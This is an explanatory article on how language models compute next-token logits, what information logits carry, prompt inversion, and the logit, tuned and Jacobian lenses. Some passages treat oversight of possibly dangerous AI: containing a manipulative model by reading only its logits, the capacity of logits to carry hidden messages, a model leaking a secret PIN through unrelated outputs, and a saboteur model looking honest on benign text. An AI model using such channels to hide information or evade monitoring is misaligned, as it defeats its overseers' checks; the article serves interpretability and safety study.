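# Next-token logits and the logit lens as hidden outputs of a language model

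## How a language model turns one forward pass into text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In chatbots and coding agents, an ordinary program outside the network turns those probabilities into text one piece at a time. Because this step is separate, a laboratory can run the model without generating any text.

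Some proposals for studying a possibly dangerous model depend on this separation. Suppose a laboratory worries that its newest model would manipulate anyone who talked to it, so it doesn't let the model write anything. Researchers instead prepare a set of texts, run the network over each one once, and save the numbers it outputs, perhaps along with some from its middle layers. Nobody has had a conversation with the model, but the saved numbers include a probability for every possible next word after each text, and anyone in the laboratory can quickly look up the most probable one. Whether the model has spoken depends partly on what "speaking" means, but also a good deal on what the numbers are and how the network computes them.

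### From tokens to logits

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the transformer as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, with no generated text fed back in. Before the pass begins, a program splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of entries or more, but the example here uses only five: "the", "key", "opens", "door" and the full stop. The prompt is "the key opens", and every number in the example is invented.

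The network first looks up a vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each token. Each token position has its own residual stream, which starts as that token's embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The paper describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to one another. The residual stream vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but it has only two in the toy model.

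Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it, in two stages. An attention block brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward block (often called an MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly shortened, layer ℓ computes

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

so that the vector after the last layer equals the embedding plus everything that any layer has added along the way. Attention in these models only looks backwards. The stream at "the" can draw on nothing but "the", while the stream at "opens" can draw on all three words. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which examines a model with 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, points out that the last position is the only one with access to the entire input. The prediction of the next token comes from there.

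Two operations remain. *VISIT* (2023), a study of how information flows through transformers, sets out their order: the last layer's vector goes through a normalisation step, and then a matrix projects the result to a vector the size of the vocabulary. The normalisation puts every vector on a common scale. The usual version, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift. Llama 2 and other recent models use a variant that leaves out the subtraction. The matrix is the unembedding matrix, W_U, and its output is the vector of logits:

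z = W_U · norm(h)

Each token in the vocabulary gets a score called a logit. W_U holds one row of numbers per token, and the token's logit is the dot product of that row with the normalised vector. If the normalised vector at "opens" is (−0.5, −1) and the row for "the" is (−1, −2), the logit for "the" is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. In this example, the rows for the other tokens give logits of 1 for the full stop, 0.5 for "door", −1.5 for "opens" and −2 for "key".

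Logits can be any size and can be negative, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The five exponentials are about 12.18, 2.72, 1.65, 0.22 and 0.14, which add up to 16.91. The model's output probabilities are therefore 0.72 for "the", 0.16 for the full stop, 0.10 for "door", and about 0.01 each for "opens" and "key". The forward pass ends with these probabilities, before any token has been chosen.

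### Choosing a token and going round again

The simplest way for a program to choose a token is to take the most probable one every time, which here would always be "the". In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this greedy decoding and note that it produces generic and often repetitive text. The common alternative is sampling, in which the program draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. It would pick "the" about 72% of the time and the full stop about 16%. Developers usually adjust the probabilities by dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "the" in the toy example rises from 0.72 to 0.94. None of these choices changes the forward pass that produced the logits.

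The program generates text by running the network repeatedly, adding one token to the input after each pass. If it draws "the" after "the key opens", it appends the word and runs the network again on "the key opens the". The fourth position holds the same word as the first, but attention can give it information from "key" and "opens", so "door" can become the most likely next token. If the program draws "door", it appends that too and runs the network a third time, perhaps getting a full stop.

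Within one forward pass, information moves up through a fixed number of layers and stops. When a program chooses a token and appends it to the input, the token carries some of the top layer's result back to the bottom layer, so the next pass can build on it. Chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as text before it answers, depends on this loop.

To keep a model's outputs from affecting its later inputs, a laboratory uses fixed inputs, which are texts that someone wrote before the experiment and that nobody changes in response to the outputs. Feedback is the opposite: a later input includes something derived from the model's earlier outputs. A model needs some form of feedback to write long text of its own.

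How much this rule limits the laboratory depends on what it wants to know. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that quotes the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" and then begins to state its sentiment. The laboratory can get the answer by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token, which takes one pass and no sampling. Their other example is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should have a high probability after the first pass, but "Darwin" only comes up once "Charles" is in the input. A researcher who appends "Charles" because the model ranked it first has used feedback, while one who had already guessed the answer and prepared a second text ending in "Charles" has not, even though the network would receive the same tokens and compute the same logits. The rule about fixed inputs therefore restricts where the input comes from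 without limiting what any given pass can reveal.

### One pass makes many predictions

The example so far has used only the last position, because generation needs only that one. But the network applies the same final steps at every position. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of how models represent facts, gives the formal statement: a transformer of this kind maps n input tokens to n probability distributions, each over the whole vocabulary. The single pass over "the key opens" therefore produced three sets of logits, and with them three sets of probabilities. Rounded, and still invented, they might be these:

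| Input up to this position | "the" | "key" | "opens" | "door" | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| the key | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| the key opens | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Developers use the upper rows to train language models. In the first and largest stage of training, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the model receives an existing text and computes a distribution over the next token at each position. The less probability it gave to the token that came next, the more the training procedure penalises it. The procedure then supplies the correct token instead of the model's own guess, a practice known as teacher forcing. Running a finished model over fixed inputs is the same computation without the weight updates, so every language model has already done this computation an enormous number of times before anyone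 talks to it.

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Using two rows of the table, the probability that "key opens" follows "the" is 0.67 × 0.75, or about 0.50. A researcher can therefore compute in one pass the probability the model assigns to any sentence, even one it would never have written unprompted.

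Permission to read a single forward pass gives access to much more than one word. For example, with a prepared document of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, one pass produces 100 million logits, one for each vocabulary token at each position.

The table also gives us less than 1,000 words written by the model would, because the model never continues from its own choices. Each row gives probabilities for the next token after the researcher's prepared text up to that point. In the first row, "door" has a probability of 0.25, but the prepared text continued with "key", so the table doesn't show what would have followed "the door".

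### Three things a researcher can keep

A researcher might keep only the chosen token from such a pass. At the last position of the toy prompt, that would most likely be "the", and the record would not show the 0.16 on the full stop or how close any other token came.

The researcher might instead keep the logits. Anyone who can open the file can then choose the next token, even if the laboratory forbids sampling, because the softmax is a fixed formula and sampling requires only a random number. If the laboratory also runs the model only on fixed inputs, it prevents the next pass, which would need the chosen token as part of its input.

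The third possibility is to keep the residual stream after each layer. In a model with the dimensions given in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, this comes to 32 × 4,096, or 131,072, numbers for every input token. If the record includes the last layer, anyone with the final normalisation and W_U can compute the logits from it. The record probably contains much more than the logits. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the embeddings and unembeddings are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves most of the others free for layers to store information. Some of that information may have only a slight effect on the next token, or affect only later tokens.

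To read a middle-layer vector as words, one has to decode it. Ferrando and colleagues show that, because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, one can split the final logits into a separate contribution from each attention head and each feed-forward block (treating the normalisation as a constant scaling). By the same reasoning, one can apply W_U to the partial sum at a middle layer and see which tokens already have the highest logits. The logit lens and its successors build on this idea.

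### Where the question comes from: microscope AI

Microscope AI is the idea of using a model without letting it act or answer. It reached the AI safety community in November 2019 through *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, by the researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019). At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. He called Hubinger's summary of his thinking pretty accurate, credited the term to his colleague Nick Cammarata, and named Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen as deep influences on the idea. Olah thought people worried about AI safety had accepted too readily that somebody must build agents, systems that take actions in the world. Developers could instead train a model to predict data, inspect what it had learned, and let people act on the insight. His example was Google Translate, which works as a tool when it produces translations,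 whereas a microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), also by Hubinger, added the condition that developers use the same inspection tools during training to verify that the model is not performing any optimisation of its own. Olah thought microscopes unlikely to compete with agents and was betting mostly on other uses of his research.

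The method has an uneven record of producing knowledge, which is a separate matter from its safety. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year later, proposed the game of Go as a test. Programs stronger than AlphaGo had been openly available for some time, and players had learned a lot from their moves, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside them. Results in chess have since been better. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes microscope AI as training a network to model a data set and then interpreting the network to learn about any predictors it has found. Its examples include chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to top grandmasters. The review adds that most scientists cannot yet use the approach because it requires expertise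 in machine learning, interpretability and the subject being studied. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) is more sceptical and attributes the mixed results to a basic limitation, which is that interpreting the model is not the same as interpreting the world.

In the 2019 proposal, Hubinger wrote that a microscope's usefulness would come from looking inside the system rather than from its output. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model. The final logits are the output that training shaped, so a laboratory that runs a model on fixed inputs and reads the logits is closer to using Google Translate than to using the microscope Olah had in mind. Reading the middle layers fits the description of a microscope better, but it begins to resemble reading the output if it means multiplying those layers by the unembedding matrix and looking at which words rank highest.

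## What the final logits carry beyond the chosen token

A reader learns from a single token only which vocabulary entry the program picked. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, so singling out one entry in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes log₂ 128,000, or about 17, bits. Most tokens carry much less, because a reader who knows the text so far can often guess them. If the five toy tokens that could follow "the key opens" were equally likely, each would carry 2.3 bits, but because "the" has a probability of 0.72, the average is about 1.2.

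The network computes all the logits from one vector by a fixed rule, and a fixed rule can't add information, so the logits can carry no more information than the vector. If the vector has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, the logits carry at most 65,536 bits, even though storing 128,000 of them at 16 bits each takes about two million. About 3,860 tokens at 17 bits each would also carry 65,536 bits.

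The ceiling of 3,860 tokens counts every pattern of digits that the memory could hold, but the network only reaches the patterns that some input produces. The ceiling also counts two vectors as different when they differ only in the last digit of one entry, although they give almost identical probabilities. It therefore doesn't show that a model could fit a message of that length into one forward pass. To use the whole ceiling, a sender would have to set every digit at will and a reader would have to know the code. Next-token training shapes the last layer's vector only to predict the next token, since no other position uses it.

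How many bits of information a file of logits carries depends on what the reader already knows, because information in this technical sense is a reduction in somebody's uncertainty. With fixed weights and a fixed input, the forward pass gives the same logits every time, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so anyone who already has them learns nothing from a second run. A reader who knows the model but not the input can use the logits to learn about the input. Someone who wrote the input can learn about the model, even with the weights on disk, because nobody can tell what billions of numbers will compute by looking at them.

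### One vector behind every logit

In the toy model, two numbers, h₁ and h₂, determine all five logits. The row for "the" is (−1, −2), so its logit of 2.5 means that −h₁ − 2h₂ = 2.5. A second token's logit gives a second equation. Unless the two rows are multiples of each other, these equations determine h₁ and h₂, and the other three logits follow. The model therefore can't set its five logits independently. The same is true of a real model that computes 128,000 logits from 4,096 numbers.

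*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) named this limit and proved that if the vector has too few dimensions for the variety of distributions in the language, the model will fail to match the true distribution in some context, whatever its parameters. The limit affects the lower ranks of the distribution more than the top. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), a model can identify the most likely token and match its probability to any precision even if the vector has only two dimensions, so in theory the bottleneck doesn't affect greedy decoding.

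Prediction also doesn't seem to need all of a wide vector. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) tested this by freezing several trained models and fitting new output matrices that could use only a limited number of independent directions. Prediction became noticeably worse only below about 1,000 directions, whatever the size of the model. A vector of 4,096 numbers therefore probably has more room than prediction needs, which is another reason to treat 65,536 bits as a loose upper bound. The experiment does not show what the extra room holds.

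The bottleneck also makes logits easy to compress. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use the fact that the softmax's denominator cancels when one subtracts one log-probability from another. Writing w_i for token i's row of the unembedding matrix, we get

ln p_i − ln p_j = z_i − z_j = (w_i − w_j) · norm(h)

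In the toy example, ln(0.72/0.16) is 1.5, the difference between the logits 2.5 and 1. Each such difference gives one linear equation in the vector's entries. If the vector has D entries, D + 1 well-chosen probabilities are enough to recover it up to a fixed linear transformation, and anyone who has W_U can solve for the vector itself. Nazir and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo requires around 4,600 probabilities, out of a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens.

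Probabilities therefore carry almost as much information as logits, missing only a single number. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an outsider who has only the probabilities can't tell how large that amount was. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) starts from this difference.

### Text and logits as one channel

If a laboratory publishes sampled text but withholds the logits, anyone who can run the same input repeatedly can still estimate the next-token probabilities by counting how often each token comes first. In 10,000 draws after "the key opens", the full stop would come up about 1,600 times, give or take 40, so the estimate would be within about 0.004 of the true probability. Rare tokens need many more draws, about 100 million to estimate a probability of one in a million to within 10%.

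In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared counting sampled tokens in this way with a faster search that some commercial interfaces allowed. The search got useful probabilities in fewer queries, which they attribute to the information carried by very unlikely words, since these almost never appear in a random sample. Repeated sampling therefore gives a rougher estimate of the same probabilities that the logits give. This doesn't work if the program always takes the top token, because running it again gives the same token and no estimate of the rest.

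A reader can also use the logits' fine resolution to recover a secret from ordinary text. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN into the instructions of the model Qwen3-8B, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked for ten random even numbers. They threw out every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number one digit away from it. They then computed how likely the model would be to produce each remaining list under different candidate PINs. About 20 lists per PIN were enough to identify the right one among 10,000 possibilities (13.3 bits of information) in 24 of 50 cases.

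Nobody could have got the PIN by reading the lists. The method needs the probabilities of the model that generated them, and scoring with a different model worked far less well. It also needs outputs that vary. From a single list, the method picked the right answer out of five possibilities (four PINs and no PIN) 77% of the time. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical and accuracy fell to the 20% expected by chance. Warning the model that someone would audit its output for leaks reduced accuracy to 44%.

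A reader with the logits would probably need only one pass instead of 20 lists. If they also had the weights and the wording of the instructions, they could run each of the 10,000 candidates and look for the one whose logits match.

### What survives behind a yes-or-no answer

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) made the most detailed comparison of what the final logits keep and lose. They showed pictures to vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and asked for a one-word answer to whether each picture contained a certain object. Such an answer carries at most one bit. They then tested how much else about the picture they could predict from the numbers the model computed to produce the answer's first token.

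The researchers tested Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. Most of the detailed results come from 2,400 images in CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes. Each image has three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. A second set of tests used ordinary photographs. The researchers also made copies of the images with increasing amounts of noise or blur.

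To measure what a set of numbers contained, they trained a probe on it, which is a small classifier (usually a linear one) that learns to predict one property of the picture. They kept all the versions of an image together when dividing the data, so that a probe couldn't succeed by having seen the same scene in training. The probes read three kinds of numbers:

- the residual stream, layer by layer;
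- the final logits, starting with just "yes" and "no" and adding more;
- tuned-lens trajectories, which follow the scores of chosen tokens through all the layers, using a lens with a trained correction for each layer.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best layer of the residual stream identified the colour of the object in the question 85% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing. A probe on only the logits for "yes" and "no" was right 14% of the time. A probe on about as many logits as the model has layers (between 33 and 41 for these models) reached 84%, almost matching the residual stream probe, which used thousands of numbers.

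Two logits were enough to predict the amount and type of noise in the image. This is less surprising, because noise pushed the models towards answering "no", which directly changed both logits.

The colour result needs some care because the question often named the object's colour. In 73% of cases it described the object in two words, such as "yellow sphere", so the probe could have been picking up the prompt as much as the picture. Fedzechkina and colleagues separated the properties that the question mentioned from those it didn't. Probes did better on the mentioned properties, but with only half as many logits as the model has layers, they could also predict the others with high accuracy. For example, they could predict a sphere's size and material when the question gave only its colour, and that information must have come from the image.

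The study also uses "top logits" in an unusual sense, to mean the scores of a fixed set of tokens that scored highest anywhere in the training data. The researchers gave the probe the exact scores of these tokens for every image, even where a token ranked low. Someone who sees only the 20 highest scores for each answer has less information. To imitate this, the researchers replaced every score outside the top 20 with the lowest score in the top 20. In the matching test, accuracy on colour for Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 84% to 37%, still three times chance. In a separate test on two properties, probes beat chance with as few as 100 labelled queries and improved little beyond about 5,000.

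The other objects in the scene left weaker traces. The percentages below, for Qwen3-VL-8B, show how well a probe could detect whether any other object had a given colour, shape, material or size.

| Numbers available to the probe | Average error in counting the other objects | Colour | Shape | Material | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 2.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best layer of the residual stream | 0.86 | 69% | 81% | 58% | 74% |
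| Tuned-lens trajectory of "yes" and "no" | 0.94 | 64% | 71% | 54% | 57% |
| Final logits for "yes" and "no" | 1.76 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Final logits, twice as many as layers | 1.34 | 65% | 68% | 50% | 50% |

The trajectory and the final logits contain the same number of values, which makes the comparison fair. They do about equally well on colour and shape, but the trajectory is much better for counting, and the final logits contain nothing about the material and size of the other objects. Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that, at equal size, the final logits generally hold less information than the trajectories about the background and about as much about the object in the question. The result varies by model. For LLaVA-7B, the final logits gave the background colours with 73% accuracy and the trajectory with 64%.

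The trajectory's advantage comes from combining layers. Lens readings from any single middle layer were almost always worse predictors than the final logits. In the early and middle layers, the favoured answer often switched between "yes" and "no" before settling, and it switched more often when the image was noisy or the object was hard to notice.

Probe accuracy rose as the probes were given more logits, peaked at somewhere between 30 and 80 depending on the model, and then fell, in many cases to chance. Extra logits can't destroy the information in the first 80, so the fall must come from the probes, which had too many inputs for the amount of training data. The scores are therefore a lower limit on the information the logits contain. They don't show what the model does with that information, since a probe can find information that plays no part in producing the answer.

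### Recovering a hidden prompt

Language model inversion tries to reconstruct the entire prompt from the model's output, rather than a single property that researchers picked in advance, such as a colour or size. Morris and colleagues trained a second language model on 2.33 million prompts to do this. Given only one next-token distribution from Llama-2 7B for each prompt, it recovered 27% of the test prompts word for word. Many of the failures kept the form of the prompt but changed the names. For example, a question about John Steinbeck, *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize came back as one about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer.

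Much of the evidence about a prompt lies in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never choose. Morris and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the next-token distributions for the two versions. Further along in the text, a measure of difference that gives most weight to likely tokens can drop to zero while the stored digits of the distributions still differ. In line with this, a second model trained to recover prompts did poorly until it had nearly the whole distribution. A model trained on text sampled from the chat version of Llama-2 recovered no prompts exactly, compared with 23% for one trained on the probabilities.

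Nazir and colleagues roughly doubled the success rate. They recovered 24% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat from their compressed form of a single distribution, and 51% from the distributions at 64 consecutive steps of generation. They think the extra steps help because a model tends to echo its prompt as it writes. A laboratory restricted to fixed inputs wouldn't get this benefit in the same way, since every step after the first depended on a token the model had chosen. Hidden system messages, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot, were much harder to recover. The reconstructions scored 38 and 34 on a 100-point measure of token overlap for two collections of system messages, compared with 89 for ordinary prompts.

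More recent methods don't need probabilities. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) lists next-token distributions and written outputs as the two main kinds of evidence, and uses the latter. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict text backwards, from a reply to the prompt before it, and needed only one reply. They report an exact-match score of 65% for the small model Qwen3-0.6B Chat, and 17% for replies from Llama-2 7B Chat. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because exact match here can't mean the share of prompts recovered in full. If it did, it couldn't be higher than token overlap, as it is for the base version of Qwen (35 against 33).

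In theory, the logits should usually be enough to recover the prompt exactly. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a standard transformer with randomly initialised weights, two different prompts give different final vectors at the last position with probability one, and that training preserves this. They compared all pairs among 100,000 prompts, about five billion, and found no two prompts with the same final vector in any model they tested. The logits determine the vector that W_U multiplies, so they should identify the prompt too.

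The proof treats the entries of the vector as real numbers with unlimited digits. A vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits has fewer possible values than there are sequences of 3,863 tokens, so some inputs must share a vector. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, so this makes little difference for ordinary text.

Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without an error, in about 28 seconds on average, by testing candidate tokens one position at a time. Their method needs the vectors from every position. The last vector alone contains enough information to identify the prompt, but they have no efficient way to recover the prompt from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same problem, also attributes the difficulty to the computation required.

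### Information about the input and information about the model

All these results concern a reader who doesn't know the input. The PIN was in the model's instructions, the colours were in the picture, and the recovered text was the prompt. Morris and colleagues say that the question they study is "pointless" in most settings, because whoever runs the model already has the prompt. A laboratory that uses fixed inputs already has them too, so it learns little from reconstructing a document that its own staff wrote.

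We can state the difference using mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let X be the input, M the model and Z the logits. Inversion studies hold the model fixed and try to recover the input, so they concern I(X; Z | M). A laboratory studying a model's knowledge or goals holds the input fixed and needs I(M; Z | X). A high value for one doesn't imply a high value for the other. If a network did nothing but encode its input in its logits, inversion would work perfectly, but the logits would reveal nothing about the network's knowledge or goals because it would have none.

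Real logits carry some of the model's own knowledge. If a prompt asks for the capital of Colombia and "Bogotá" gets the highest score, that fact came from the weights. But the chosen token alone would have shown that, and there is less evidence on whether the remaining scores add anything about the model.

*The First to Know*, a 2024 study of vision-language models, comes closer. Linear probes trained on the logits for the first token of a reply could detect unanswerable questions about an image, deceptive questions, and prompts that tried to get around the model's safety training. The models sometimes still gave false or harmful replies, and the signal faded in the logits for later tokens. So the first logits can show that a model's processing has distinguished a bad question from a good one even when the reply doesn't reflect it. But whether a question is answerable is a fact about the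 question, and the researchers had to know it beforehand to train the probe.

A cleaner experiment would keep the inputs identical and vary the model. Researchers could train many copies of one network to differ in a hidden fact or a hidden aim, run them all on the same prepared texts, and give a reader only the logits. If the reader could tell which copy had produced them, the logits would have to carry information about the model. Comparing this reader with a second one who sees only the top token at each position would show how much the rest of the distribution adds. The logits have enough capacity for this, since telling a thousand copies apart takes only ten bits.

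The reader must also meet a harder requirement, which is to succeed on facts or aims that were absent from its training. The Apple probes needed at least 100 labelled examples, and nobody has labels for the unknown aims of a new model. Even a reader that passed this test might have found a by-product of training that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. To show that it had found an aim, the researchers would have to alter the corresponding part of the network and see the behaviour change.

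Whether logits can distinguish two models also depends on the input. A model that intends to sabotage its developers' code might assign the same probabilities as an honest one throughout a page about baking bread, and then no method of reading those logits would tell them apart.

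## How the logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens read the middle layers

Researchers can't tell which words a middle layer's vector relates to by looking at its thousands of numbers. A lens converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so they can read the few that score highest. The three best-known lenses all end with the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix, but differ in what they do to the vector first. The logit lens leaves it unchanged. The tuned lens applies a correction trained to predict the model's output, and the Jacobian lens transforms the vector according to the layer's average effect on the output at the current and later positions.

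Researchers can apply any of the three lenses to vectors saved from one pass over a fixed input. No lens can add information to a vector, so the lenses differ in which of the vector's features they translate into words.

### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), by a researcher who uses the name nostalgebraist. It takes the formula for the output probabilities and puts a middle layer's vector where the last layer's vector belongs:

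logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

The post tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and a stream 1,600 numbers wide, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. The middle layers' top words were often wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the early top word was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early top word was "million", though the correct word was "billion" and the model's final prediction was a comma. The top words were usually nonsense in the very early layers, then words of roughly the right kind, then better guesses. By the middle of the network, the model's eventual top choice was usually already ranked high.

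It isn't obvious that the logit lens should work on middle layers, since only the last layer's vector is trained to give sensible logits when multiplied by W_U. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as an approximation that sets everything the later layers add to zero. This loses little near the top of the network, where few layers remain to add anything.

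The approximation also requires the middle layers to use the same coordinates as the last one, and nostalgebraist gives two reasons why they might. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so it can easily leave the existing contents alone. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. Neither reason guarantees shared coordinates. A network could do the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vector at every layer, which would lose no information but make its logit lens readings meaningless.

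Some real models come close to this. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, their example passage produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The lens also favoured certain tokens whatever the text. To measure this bias, they averaged the lens's distribution over many texts and compared it with the average of the model's real output. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, despite the models' very different sizes. A token can therefore top a logit lens reading because the lens ranks it highly for every input.

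### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to repair these faults. It multiplies the vector by a matrix A_ℓ and adds a fixed vector b_ℓ before the usual last steps:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The tuned lens's matrix can undo a change of coordinates between layer ℓ and the last layer. Its fixed vector represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero.

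Each layer has its own A_ℓ and b_ℓ, which the researchers trained without changing the model. They ran the model over ordinary text and adjusted the lens to bring its distribution at each position closer to the model's final distribution. Training took 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each. Because the target was the model's own output rather than the next word in the text, learning facts that the model lacked would not have helped the lens match it.

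"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested the method on models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and consistently predicted text better, including on BLOOM. A lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, with little or no drop in performance. The paper also tested whether the lens used features that matter to the model, by finding the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's predictions and removing them from the model itself. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

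### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced the results in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*.

The idea is to measure what a layer's vector does to the output. Suppose a researcher changes one entry of h_ℓ at one position by a tiny amount. The change passes up through the remaining layers and alters the last layer's vector at that position. Through attention, it also alters the last layer's vector at later positions. The Jacobian is the matrix of all these rates of change, with a row for each entry of the final vector and a column for each entry of the middle one. Because the network isn't linear, the Jacobian is different for every text, so the J-lens uses an average:

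J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, taken from text like that used in pretraining. For a stream 4,096 numbers wide, the result is one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 for each layer. A reading then takes one extra multiplication:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix I, the Jacobian lens is exactly the logit lens. The identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged, so the logit lens is the special case in which the later layers pass the vector on as it is. The two lenses give the same reading at the last layer because no layers follow it.

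Fitting the lens doesn't require the model to generate text, because the later positions in the average are positions in existing text. It does require a lot of computation. According to Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, each passage takes one forward pass and as many backward passes as the vector has entries. But the lens only has to be fitted once per model, and Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on as few as ten passages beat the logit lens and tuned lens in their tests. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B.

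The average removes effects specific to one text. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of several outside experts Anthropic invited to comment on the work, call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method". Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that averaging separates what a model is poised to report from what happens to affect its output in one context.

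In his technical review in the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why later positions matter. The network retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", before the text mentions a sport. "Basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word there, but it is quite likely to come up soon. A lens that only predicts the next word is therefore unlikely to show it, while the J-lens also measures effects on later positions. Nanda reads the paper's tests as showing that a J-lens restricted to the current position is only mildly better than the logit lens, and that most of the measured gain therefore comes from the later positions.

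### One vector, three readings

The toy model from earlier shows how the lenses can give different readings of the same vector. Its unembedding rows are (−1, −2) for "the", (2, 1) for "key", (−1, 2) for "opens", (1, −1) for "door" and (−2, 0) for the full stop. We assume the vector at "opens" is (1, 1) after a middle layer, and omit the normalisation to keep the sums short.

The logit lens multiplies (1, 1) directly by the rows of the unembedding matrix. Suppose the later layers, on average, rotate a vector clockwise by 90 degrees. The J-lens then sends (1, −1) to the unembedding matrix. The tuned lens has learned to predict the final vector, so if it works perfectly, it sends (−0.5, −1), the vector the toy model ends with.

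| Lens | Vector it unembeds | "the" | "key" | "opens" | "door" | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 1) | −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Tuned lens | (−0.5, −1) | 2.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
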